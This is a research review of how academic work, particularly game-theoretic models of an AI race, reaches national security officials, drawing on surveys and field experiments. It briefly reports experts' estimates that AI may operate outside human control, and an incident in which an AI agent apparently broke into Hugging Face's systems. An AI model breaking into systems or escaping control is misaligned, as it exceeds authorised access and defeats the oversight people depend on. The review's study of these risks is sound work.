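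This overconfidence worsened the officials' Brier scores, a measure of accuracy on which lower is better. If a batch of statements is 57% true and an official says 90% for each, the average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or 0.354. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.250, and picking probabilities at random would score about 0.335. The officials' overall average was 0.280, because they did better on other answers, but 68% of them would still have scored better by answering 50% throughout. The statements they thought more likely were in fact true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled the benefit of that knowledge.

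These were quick survey answers, whereas officials preparing a real assessment have time, colleagues and reviewers. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit found the opposite bias: analysts claimed too little certainty. Friedman therefore treats his results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions tend to anchor later judgment, and because senior officials often make decisions without much formal analysis, as he says they did when considering the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

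Friedman also tried to correct the bias, in an experiment that comes closer than the others to testing how officials respond to quantitative research. Before answering the questions, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading a short account of how earlier participants had done. It included a graph of stated probabilities against the share of statements that proved true, and an explanation that almost everyone would have scored better by claiming less certainty. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

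The officials who read the account had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. That closed about 40% of the gap to 0.250, the score they would have received by assigning a 50% chance every time. The gain is modest, but the account took only two minutes to read, and its readers were military officers and diplomats learning that people like them were bad at part of their job. It also included something they could do immediately, which fits Weiss and Bucuvalas's utility test.

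Officials may have learned very little from the material, though. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to their claiming less certainty, which the material had in effect told them to do. He also measured the effect in the same sitting, so it may not have lasted. Even so, officials who read a statistical finding and a graph acted on them straight away, which fits the fairly good ratings officials gave quantitative analysis in 2017.

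### Stories and expert information about AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important as expert information* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the closest thing to a direct test of narrative against expertise on AI. It was a field experiment, meaning it took place in people's normal working lives. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They randomly varied which of six messages each legislator received, and all six included an invitation to a webinar about AI that December.

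Some messages told a story about growing competition between the United States and China, and others told one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Other messages gave neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

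Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those in the comparison group, and expert information raised engagement about as much. Schiff and Schiff had expected expert information to do better, because AI is technical and governments put a lot of effort into acquiring experts.

Some messages stressed the economic and geopolitical consequences of AI, and others stressed the social and ethical ones. The study detected no difference in how much legislators of either party engaged with the two kinds. This is mild evidence against the idea that officials only pay attention to AI when it is presented as competition with China. However, state legislators don't make foreign policy, and a defence official might well be more interested in an arms race than in a wrongful arrest.

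The 30% increase is relative, and response rates to emails are usually low. If 5% of the comparison group had responded (an invented figure), the increase would raise the rate to 6.5%, or three more legislators in every 200. With about 2,400 legislators receiving each kind of message, stories or expertise, and 6.5% responding to each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points. The experiment could not then rule out that one kind worked a fifth better than the other, so "just as effective" would mean that any difference was probably not large.

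Clicks measure attention, and an aide may have made some of them. Nobody asked the legislators afterwards whether they believed the message or had changed their minds. Attention is still worth measuring because politicians receive far more information than they can use. Senninger and Seeberg start from this problem in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* and list four kinds of information that compete for politicians' attention: public concern, the priorities of rival parties, news stories and statistics.

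The expert information in the AI experiment was a plain factual summary, not a formal model, and the stories were not about rival developers cutting corners on safety. A closer test would give one group of officials a payoff table and another the same argument in a paragraph, then ask both groups what should happen if the payoffs changed. That would measure both whether officials opened the argument and whether they understood it.

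The date also matters because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and many legislators had probably never thought about AI policy. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in states without AI laws were significantly more likely to engage with the messages, which suggests that the novelty of the subject helped. AI may also have become more partisan since then, so the finding that party made no difference is probably the 2021 result least likely to still hold. Early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines whether that is changing, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of legislative debates.

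### Whose story it is

More recent email trials suggest that "a story" is too broad a category. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, describes five randomised trials by researchers at Pennsylvania State University. The researchers sent 5,946 to 11,212 emails per trial to federal and state policymakers who had shown an interest in substance use. All the emails offered a fact sheet, and some also included a personal story.

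In the first two trials, policymakers clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender described their own experience with substance use or reasons for studying it. When the sender told someone else's story, policymakers opened the emails, answered them and clicked on the fact sheet less often. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suggests that telling someone else's story may seem inauthentic.

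Emails with stories did well in the AI experiment, even though the story of Robert Williams was also about someone other than the sender. The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Schiff and Schiff compared a story with an email that advertised a think tank and contained almost nothing about AI, while the Pennsylvania State researchers compared facts plus a story with the same facts alone. A story can do better than such an advertisement without adding anything to a good fact sheet. Substance use also differs from AI because many senders have a personal history with it and most policymakers already know something about it.

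Researchers have also begun to run experiments on AI policy with national legislators. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper with Chung and Kim on how members of South Korea's National Assembly want AI governed. The study is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features the researchers vary at random. This design is good for finding out which policies legislators prefer, which is a different question from what kind of evidence would change their preferences.

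### From attention to positions

Getting more clicks on an email doesn't necessarily win votes. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, went further by briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state in person, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. Working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each legislator on four chosen at random. On average, about 19 legislators were briefed on each bill and 56 were not, so he could compare the two groups' positions on it. The Niskanen Center presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers, in which good information affects what they support.

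*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The researchers tracked legislators' positions using two public measures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed those positions.

The difference may come from who presented the information. Zelizer was working for the legislators' own colleagues, while a lobbyist works for a client, which gives legislators good reason to discount what the lobbyist says about a bill. The officials Friedman studied likewise learned about their overconfidence in a course at their own college, from a researcher with no obvious stake in the answer. These cases are too different in other ways to prove this explanation, but it would fit the truth test, because officials who can't judge the quality of an analysis have to judge the person who brings it.

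### What officials can't report, and what experiments miss

In 2017 officials ranked "too quantitative" last among the obstacles to using academic work, but numbers may have clouded some officials' judgment without their knowing or admitting it. The hostage experiment avoids both problems. Each official read the scenario in either words or numbers, so none could try to give consistent answers across the two versions, and they didn't have to understand their own reactions. TRIP's experiment on expert consensus also used random assignment, but it asked officials to predict what they would do.

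Friedman's results give another reason not to rely on what officials say about themselves. Nearly all of his participants would have scored better if they had been less certain, and he thinks this is partly because few national security officials ever get feedback on their judgments. They also get hardly any feedback on what influences them. They may be more accurate about their reading habits, since remembering whether one reads a journal is easier than estimating the chance of a ceasefire.

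Self-report is better for studying slow influence. Friedman's longest treatment took two minutes, and the webinar was over by the end of 2021. Experiments of this kind can't detect whether a university course changes how an officer thinks 20 years later, but a survey might. Self-report also lets officials give their reasons. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser know that support for the raid fell but not why. The few sentences of justification they collected from each respondent are the natural place to look for an explanation.

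Surveys also measure whether officials ever encounter the material, whereas experimenters hand it to them. In 2011, about 7% of officials had read Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's own books or journal articles on expected utility, and about 58% had read Samuel Huntington's essay in *Foreign Affairs*. If Bueno de Mesquita's work changed the minds of half its readers and Huntington's essay changed one in ten (both rates are invented), the scholarly work would change the minds of 3.5% of all officials and the essay almost 6%, even though the scholarly work would be five times as persuasive in an experiment.

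## A survey of foreign policy journalists as carriers of academic ideas

Officials rate newspapers far above scholarly journals as a source of information for their work, so any academic research that reaches them second-hand may well come through reporters. *International Relations Scholars, the Media, and the Dilemma of Consensus* (2025) presents the results of TRIP's spring 2019 survey of reporters.

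The researchers compiled a list of 1,059 journalists who covered international affairs or American foreign policy for newspapers, magazines, websites and broadcasters. Two prominent foreign policy reporters, David Sanger and Eric Schmitt, endorsed the invitation to take the survey, and 183 journalists (17%) responded. They resembled the rest of the list in age, gender and education, but reporters who like academics were probably more willing to answer questions about them, which a demographic comparison can't show.

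### How reporters use research

Among the journalists, 93% said they related social science research to their work at least a few times a year, and 37% said they did so at least a few times a week. The researchers conclude that the media is an important conveyor of academic knowledge. But in TRIP's 2017 survey of officials, 54% said they used social science at least a few times a week. If both groups answered accurately, reporters use social science less often than the officials they are supposed to pass it on to. Reporters could still matter, because one reporter can reach thousands of officials, including those who never look at research themselves.

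Reporters most often look for academic research when gathering background for a story. Majorities also look for it when they want extra information or someone to quote, and 28% do so when searching for a topic. A scholar whose work supplies only background may not be mentioned in the article, so an official who reads it can't tell that research shaped it.

Reporters ranked "too quantitative" last among the obstacles, as officials had, but 39% still called it a significant obstacle, and 66% said the same of jargon. The researchers also cite a review that found low statistical knowledge among journalists. A reporter who is happy to use statistics may be unable to check them, and can then pass on only the scholar's own summary. This must be even more true of proofs, though the published results don't distinguish formal models from other research.

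Social media use is the best evidence that journalists connect scholars with officials who would otherwise not encounter them. Of the journalists surveyed, 91% followed scholars of foreign affairs on platforms such as Twitter, and 64% of those saw scholars' posts every day. Fewer than a quarter of officials in the 2017 survey followed any scholar on such platforms.

### How reporters convey agreement among experts

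TRIP also ran an experiment on the journalists. It told some that 52% of international relations scholars supported an arms control agreement and others that 93% did, then asked what share of the experts they quoted would be in favour. It asked a similar question about economists and a trade agreement.

| Share of scholars in favour | Quoted experts in favour, arms control | Quoted experts in favour, trade |
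| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| 93% | 74.9% | 73.3% |

When scholars were divided, the mix of views reporters quoted matched the division almost exactly. When scholars nearly all agreed, as on the arms control question, reporters still gave a quarter of the quotes to dissenters, who made up only 7% of the profession. Each dissenter was therefore more than four times as likely to be quoted as each supporter.

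The journalists disagreed with one another, which the averages do not show. Some wanted 93% of their sources to hold the majority view, the same share as among scholars, while many others would have included far more dissenters. Part of the reason may be that a reporter with room for only four experts cannot quote a dissenter without making dissent at least 25% of the sources, which is close to the average answer. The researchers also suggest a more favourable explanation, that quoting dissenters protects readers when most experts turn out to be wrong.

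The journalists were answering questions about an imaginary article, but the researchers point to similar behaviour in real ones. International relations scholars overwhelmingly opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, yet major American newspapers gave too much space to academics who supported it.

TRIP's 2017 experiment on officials gives an idea of how much this could matter. In it, 77% said a 93% consensus would make them more likely to support a policy, but only 56% said the same of a 74% consensus. An official who judged expert opinion by counting quotes in a newspaper would take a 93% consensus for one of about 75%. This is only a rough guide, because few officials count quotes and both experiments rely on people predicting their own behaviour. But it suggests that a scholarly consensus loses some persuasive force in the press. A lone scholar with a surprising result, which could well come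 from a formal model, may get more coverage than colleagues think the result deserves.

### What scholars supply

Many scholars report contact with the press. In late 2019, researchers contacted 5,251 people who teach or study international relations at American universities and colleges, and 971 replied. Of these, 69% reported media interviews or appearances and 63% had written opinion pieces or blog posts. Fewer had done consulting without public credit (about 49%), written policy briefs (41%), or held a full-time post in a government agency, think tank or similar organisation (19%). Over the previous five years, 58% had engaged with policy audiences at least several times a year.

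The scholars who replied were more interested in public work than their colleagues. About 21% of them had written for The Monkey Cage since 2013, compared with 12% of all the scholars contacted. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this and got similar results.

Among security specialists, quantitative and qualitative scholars were about equally likely to engage at least several times a year (55% and 57%), but qualitative scholars were more than twice as likely to do so every month. The comparison did not separate out scholars who build formal models.

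Nearly half of scholars with named chairs said they valued their own conclusions over the scholarly consensus, compared with 29% of assistant professors. A reporter who calls a famous professor to find out what most scholars in the field think may therefore hear the professor's own conclusions instead.

Universities give scholars little reason to translate their research carefully for policymakers. *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* (Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney, 2018) reports how much 1,620 scholars thought various publications count towards tenure. On average, they valued an opinion piece at slightly more than a quarter of an article in a top journal and a policy report at slightly more than half. Fewer than 9% of 7,792 peer-reviewed articles contained an explicit policy recommendation, compared with 41% of articles in *Foreign Affairs* and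 *Foreign Policy*. Someone else usually has to work out what the research implies for policy, and that person may not know which of its assumptions matter.

### What officials read as students

Academic ideas can also reach officials indirectly through their education. Sean Lynn-Jones edited *International Security*, a Harvard-based journal that publishes unusually many policy recommendations, for most of 1987 to 2018. In *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, Lynn-Jones (2023) argues that journal articles rarely affect policy immediately, but that the articles future officials read as students can shape how they see the world decades later.

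The first half of this argument is more convincing, because an editor would have every reason to boast of his journal's influence. Lynn-Jones knows of no case in which one of the journal's articles persuaded, for example, a secretary of defense to adopt a policy. Some authors reported that White House staff were reading their work, but none claimed to have shaped American policy. He adds that authors might not know if they had, since officials can discuss an article in secret or without naming its author.

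He admits that the slow influence on students is hard to measure, and his evidence for it is mostly indirect. Many university courses appear to assign the journal's articles, and the journal's article collections sold well for years. The editors tried to make every article readable for an advanced undergraduate in political science, so the articles most likely to influence students in this way are those that require little mathematics.

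Teaching can convey more of an academic idea than the press does, however. A student who works through the payoff table for an arms race may remember years later why both sides arm, and might even notice when a real case has different payoffs. Teaching is probably a formal model's best chance of reaching an official intact, but it is very slow. Someone who reads an article at 22 may not become an assistant secretary for another 30 years, which is a serious drawback on a subject that changes as fast as AI.

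### What survives on the way

In a 2021 article in *Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave compared academic theories that gain political influence to viruses that escape from a laboratory. Duck of Minerva's *Political-Science Lab Leaks* (2021) opened a debate on the comparison. One contribution, *How Can We Vaccinate Against Viral Political Science?* (2021), summarises the danger as the loss of caveats and "scope conditions", the circumstances in which a theory is meant to hold. It also argues that Musgrave explains too little about how theories escape.

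Musgrave's main example was the democratic peace. Michael Doyle's 1983 article, which made the idea prominent, was about the absence of war between liberal states. In his 1994 State of the Union address, Bill Clinton told Congress that "Democracies don't attack each other," without limiting the claim to liberal states. That limit matters to anyone who uses the theory to justify holding elections in a country without a free press or independent courts, because such a country might become a democracy of some kind without becoming a liberal state.

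More can be lost when a journalist passes on a formal model. In the repeated arms race described earlier, restraint depends on whether each state values the future above a threshold set by the payoffs. A newspaper might report that rivals can avoid an arms race if they think long-term. An official might later remember only that arms races are avoidable, or just the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" and a professor's name. Without the payoffs and the threshold, the official can't tell when the conclusion fails.

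Defenders of trickle-down can fairly reply that the mathematics still mattered, because it determined which conclusion the scholar passed on. That is true if the model changed the scholar's mind or settled a dispute, but not if people already believed the conclusion. Politicians worried about naval arms races before 1914, decades before anyone devised the prisoner's dilemma, so an official today could fear an arms race without any influence from game theory.

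### Why an official could truthfully say "no"

An official who learns a model's conclusion from an analyst's memo, or from a newspaper article that doesn't name the scholar, can honestly deny that the model had any influence. The official may not even remember a decision that the research could have influenced, since policies often build up from small steps in several offices.

The 2011 survey could not have detected this, because Avey and Desch asked about influence only when officials recognised the theory's name. The estimate of about 9% for expected utility therefore covers only influence that officials knew about, and the total could be higher.

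But the same reasoning can protect any claim of influence from evidence, even a claim that astrology influences foreign policy. If officials say they know a model, its supporters can count that as success, and if officials have never heard of it, supporters can say that it trickled down.

Scholars disagree about how academic ideas affect policy, even when the ideas plainly reached officials. James Goldgeier, writing on Duck of Minerva, was surprised that Musgrave called the democratic peace the most dangerous leak from political science. Another Duck of Minerva contributor largely agreed with Musgrave and thought political science regularly seeps into policy debate. A president quoted the democratic peace to Congress and experts still can't agree on its effects, so a claim about a model that no official has mentioned deserves much less confidence.

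### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers could trace a model's influence by searching government documents for an unusual term, number or mistake that came from that model and nowhere else. For example, a memo's claim that restraint depends on how heavily each side discounts the future would point towards game theory, whereas a warning that arms races are dangerous could have come from anywhere.

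Timing also helps an article gain influence. George Kennan's 1947 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which proposed containing the Soviet Union, mostly explained an existing policy, although it is the usual example of an article that changed policy. Lynn-Jones points out that Kennan was a government official at the time and that American policy already reflected many of his ideas, partly because of a long telegram he had sent from Moscow the year before.

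The influence of some scholarship can be traced. When John Mearsheimer criticised the navy's wartime strategy in 1985, the chief of naval operations tried to answer him by releasing a declassified version of it, and the navy secretary later debated him on television. In 1991 a group at Harvard published a report on securing Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Lynn-Jones says its recommendations influenced the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle those weapons. The group had promoted its ideas in forms ranging from opinion pieces to congressional testimony. In both cases the scholars took their arguments to officials or the public themselves, so neither is an example of trickle-down, and neither argument was a formal model.

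A long-running version of the experiment suggested earlier, which compares a formal model with the same argument in prose, could test the classroom route. Military colleges could randomly assign seminars to study either the model or the prose version. Years later, researchers could give the former students a case in which the argument's conclusion no longer holds, without mentioning the model. If those who had studied the model were better at noticing that the conclusion didn't hold, the model would have influenced them whether or not they remembered its name.

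## The 2026 survey of national security practitioners on artificial intelligence

When TRIP asked officials in 2022 to choose the country's most important foreign policy issues, artificial intelligence was not among the named options. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey entirely about AI, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In it, 111 people, most of them current or former US officials, answered more than 70 questions. Some of the questions concern topics that AI race models also address: rivalry with China, the danger of losing control of AI, and the trade-off between speed and safety.

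### Who answered

The institute recruited people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Ninety-five people answered online and 16 in an interview. The institute offered $150 to everyone who finished.

About 87% of respondents serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among them, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council. The other 13%, about 14 people, are outside experts such as academics and technologists. The published results don't separate their answers from the officials'.

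Most respondents were AI specialists; 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% work on AI's risks or opportunities as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is important and who care about the kinds of risk the institute studies. About 32% of those invited completed the survey, four times TRIP's response rate in 2022. The higher rate doesn't make the sample more representative, because people in a think tank's network are easier to recruit.

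The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and was a partner in it. It runs the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans unless scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), which announced the survey, linked it to the funder's commitment to "educating policymakers on the national security implications" of such systems. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organisation that advised on the questions.

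### China, loss of control and catastrophe

A majority of respondents (54%) said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce the risk and 27% were uncertain. The remaining 12% chose "other", and most of them said the effect would depend on conditions such as how the countries use AI and which is ahead. These answers come closest to the reasoning of a formal model, in which the conclusion changes with the conditions.

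Respondents may have expected escalation without expecting the kind of race described in AI race models, in which rivals cut corners on safety because each fears falling behind. They may have been thinking of a false alarm in a crisis, for example. When they ranked the risks of using AI in the military, their top concern was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, which could happen even if neither country hurried to build better AI.

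The institute also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, misdescribes this result by saying that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. The 33% is a probability, not a share of respondents, and someone who gives that answer thinks the event is twice as likely not to happen as to happen. The published figures show that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought it more likely than not, since at least a quarter answered 75% or more and no more than half answered above 33%. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*,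 quotes the report's lead author going further and calling respondents "very confident" that it will happen.

The probabilities are better evidence of how worried respondents are than of what will happen. Officials in Friedman's experiments were badly overconfident on questions with known answers, and some respondents here had trouble with the format. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would match humans, and did the same for AI surpassing humans. The years should come in that order, but 17 respondents gave them out of order and two more gave them exactly backwards. Together they make up about one in six respondents, in a group that works on AI risk for a living, though some may have misread the form.

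In the most quoted result, 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Respondents chose from ranges of probability, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's two answers.

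Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 61% combines the first two groups. They total 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed, but the report's foreword calls them "a majority of respondents". The nine shouldn't count as finding the risk too high, because each person's estimate could be above or below their limit within the same range. That leaves 25 people, or 23% of the sample, who clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept. Many of the others stated no limit, since 24% of those asked for one said they were too uncertain to give it.

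### Speed against safety

The question closest to an AI race model is about balancing the speed of AI development against safety concerns, and respondents chose one of five positions. The report's text does not quote the question, but the caption to the results describes it as a trade-off in AI regulation.

| Position | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly prioritize speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
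| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritize safety | 12% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the answers as slightly skewed toward caution. The two safety answers add up to 32% and the two speed answers to 29%, a difference of about three people. The sample probably overrepresents people worried about AI, so this difference is no evidence that national security officials in general prefer caution. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where about 13 people strongly prioritized safety and two strongly prioritized speed.

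As the report describes it, the question does not mention a rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government can believe that everyone is moving too fast and still choose speed, because slowing down alone would be worse. An official who reasons this way might answer "lean toward speed" and also say that the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable. If many of the 25 people who rated the risk above the level they would accept also leaned toward speed, that would suggest they see AI as a prisoner's dilemma. The institute has the data to check this but has not published the comparison.

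Other answers may reflect similar reasoning. Most respondents (61%) said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Yet they rated international coordination lowest among ways of reducing catastrophic AI risk. People who see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma would likely want mutual restraint but doubt that anyone can arrange it. So would people who have watched arms control negotiations, and many of these respondents have worked at the State Department. In their written answers, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that made American AI less capable.

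### How much the sample matters

Sample size can't prevent bias, although the foreword says the size of this sample was designed to avoid bias in either direction. If the institute had recruited 1,000 people through the same networks, their average answers would probably lean the same way as those of the 111 in the sample, with less random error.

Still, the institute doesn't seem to have surveyed mainly campaigners. Only 12% strongly prioritized safety, and about three quarters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 10%. Several said the idea of human-level AI was not a useful basis for policy and accused companies of bending the definition to attract investment. The funder campaigns on AI risk, which is a better reason to distrust the choice of questions and headlines than to distrust the answers. The lead author's remark about loss of control and the foreword's use of the 61% figure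 both make respondents look more alarmed than they were.

The survey's main advantage is that it is recent. TRIP last surveyed officials in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The 2026 respondents also include many people now in government. Mauro quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who said at the survey's launch that the institute had previously found this group very difficult to reach. Even so, the results are already dated. The institute closed the survey on 15 July, just before OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lead author is sure that this and similar incidents would have changed the answers.

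A sample of AI specialists could even be an advantage for studying which academic work reaches officials, because they should be the officials most likely to have read AI race models. If the survey had asked whether they had, the result would have been a rough upper limit for officials in general, and a low figure would have been especially informative.

### Where officials get technical judgment

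The institute asked respondents to describe the most important gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many answered that government lacks people who can judge the technology and therefore depends on the companies that sell it. One wrote that the policy community is "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality", and another warned that companies could use officials' ignorance to shape policy for profit. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, in its coverage of the survey, described this concern as a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

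Respondents also said government can't test AI systems independently and so has to take companies' claims on trust. Some wanted more public funding for research into where AI fails in security work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say how many people made each point. They used language models to help find themes in the written answers, and team members then read the answers in full to check and refine the analysis.

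The respondents are mostly specialists describing colleagues who know less than they do. Specialists have some interest in saying that government needs more specialists, but they are also well placed to notice when a senior official repeats a company's sales pitch.

Officials who can't apply Weiss and Bucuvalas's truth test themselves have to rely on whoever brings the argument. On AI, the sources with the most technical authority are companies with a commercial interest in the answer. But the complaints are about what AI systems can do, and officials may feel much more able to judge for themselves how China will behave.

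### Agreement is not evidence of reading

The published results don't cover what respondents read or which arguments persuaded them, and the institute's description of the survey's five sections doesn't mention a question about either. The closest question was whether respondents were familiar with various advanced AI concepts, which doesn't show where they learned them. In 2011, Avey and Desch asked officials how they had come across each theory they knew. A similar question would have fitted easily into the 2026 survey, which took 30 to 50 minutes.

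The survey answers don't show that academic research influenced respondents, even where the two seem to agree. An AI race model might conclude that competition makes dangerous AI more likely, and 54% of respondents expect AI to worsen relations with China, but people can reach that belief in many ways. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that talk of an AI race with China has become a favourite of both parties in Congress. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, warned that the United States was about to lose the race because China was building coal-fired power plants, an argument that doesn't require a formal model. Members also use the race to justify very different policies, so two politicians who both say "race" may not agree on a conclusion.

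Belief in the danger of AI can also spread without academic research. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 140 lawmakers. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* credits much of the group's later progress to constituents' emails and to members of Parliament seeing trusted colleagues get involved. This is the group's own account, but the mechanism is plausible and does not involve reading models.

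An official's agreement with AI race models is weak evidence that they have read one. Suppose, hypothetically, that five officials in every 100 have read a model, that four of those five expect AI to increase the risk of escalation, and that half of the other 95 expect the same for other reasons. About 52 of the 100 then hold this view, but only four of them have read a model, so learning that an official holds it raises the chance that they have read one from 5% to about 8%. The chance would rise much further only if hardly anyone held the view without reading a model, which is very unlikely given how popular race talk is in Congress.

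Even when practitioners have read a model, their agreement with it doesn't show that it caused their beliefs, because someone already worried about China is more likely to read a paper on an AI race.

Respondents to the survey wrote more than 1,000 answers in their own words, and the institute has invited researchers to analyse the data. Researchers could easily search the answers for terms such as "prisoner's dilemma" or for the names of people who build race models. None of the quotations in the report mentions game theory or names a scholar, but this is weak evidence because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose them to illustrate themes. Even a full search that found nothing would show little, because nobody asked respondents to name their sources.

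### Robert Jervis and the wording of the questions

The survey's designers drew on academic theory. The report's introduction begins with Robert Jervis, the political scientist who tied with Thomas Schelling for sixth place when officials named influential scholars in 2011. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* for the argument that many conflicts come from how leaders perceive each other, and fewer than one might think from real clashes of interest. For example, a leader who sees a defensive arms build-up as aggressive may respond in a way that starts a conflict neither side wanted. The researchers reason that officials' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as what AI can really do. They use this argument to justify surveying opinions, but they don't use the book to explain the results, and they don't say that respondents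 had read it.

A second work by Jervis, a 1978 article on the security dilemma, had a more practical effect. The dilemma is that one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Jervis argued that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the debate over the balance between offence and defence shaped several lines of questioning. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 57% expected AI to favour attackers. Of the 25 who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 52% thought AI favoured offence. Jervis's article draws on game theory, including the prisoner's dilemma, but explains it in prose with small payoff tables, much as Schelling did.

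The same passage cites a more mathematical article by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance. (The footnote names a different article by mistake.) They use simple formal models of invasions and cyberattacks to argue that extra investment can favour attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A think tank therefore used an argument from a formal model in designing a survey of officials, although the model is not about an AI race. But in the published results, the questions on the balance between attack and defence are about which side AI will favour and don't mention how much each side invests. The level of investment, on which the model's answer depends, seems to have been dropped before officials saw the questions.

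This modestly supports the trickle-down position. A think tank's staff read academic work and passed part of it on. Respondents answered questions framed by Jervis's ideas, whether or not they had heard of him.

### Other recent surveys

Surveys of officials' views on AI are still rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials by Horowitz and Khan. That study covered uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, and approval varied widely by use.

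More recent surveys of legislators and their staff mostly ask about domestic policy. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of congressional aides surveyed by CNCT Capitol Pulse wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI, with almost no difference between the parties. In Britain, YouGov surveyed just over 100 members of Parliament for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Neither result is relevant to an international race, but the aides' agreement across parties is consistent with Schiff and Schiff's finding that legislators of both parties engaged with AI messages at similar rates.

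A much larger survey, by the consultancy Penta Group, did ask about sources of information. It covered 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies between February and April 2026. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* shows that 51% put AI in their top three from a list of 18 issues, more than for any other issue. The list had little on defence or foreign policy, so this doesn't mean they rank AI above war.

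Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of Penta's respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI about level with experts and web searches as a source. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 42% were most likely to use it for background research on policies and issues.

TRIP's surveys could not have covered chatbots, because policymakers had hardly begun to use them when the last survey ended. A chatbot may be better than a newspaper at explaining a formal model, since an official can ask what happens if the payoffs change and get an answer at once. It may also give the conclusion without naming the author, as newspapers sometimes do. The published figures don't show whether policymakers ask chatbots about formal models.

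## Game-theoretic models of an AI race and who has cited them

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). The paper examines how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build a powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, published the paper as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016.

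### How the model works

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winning team's *s* is the probability that the AI works; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

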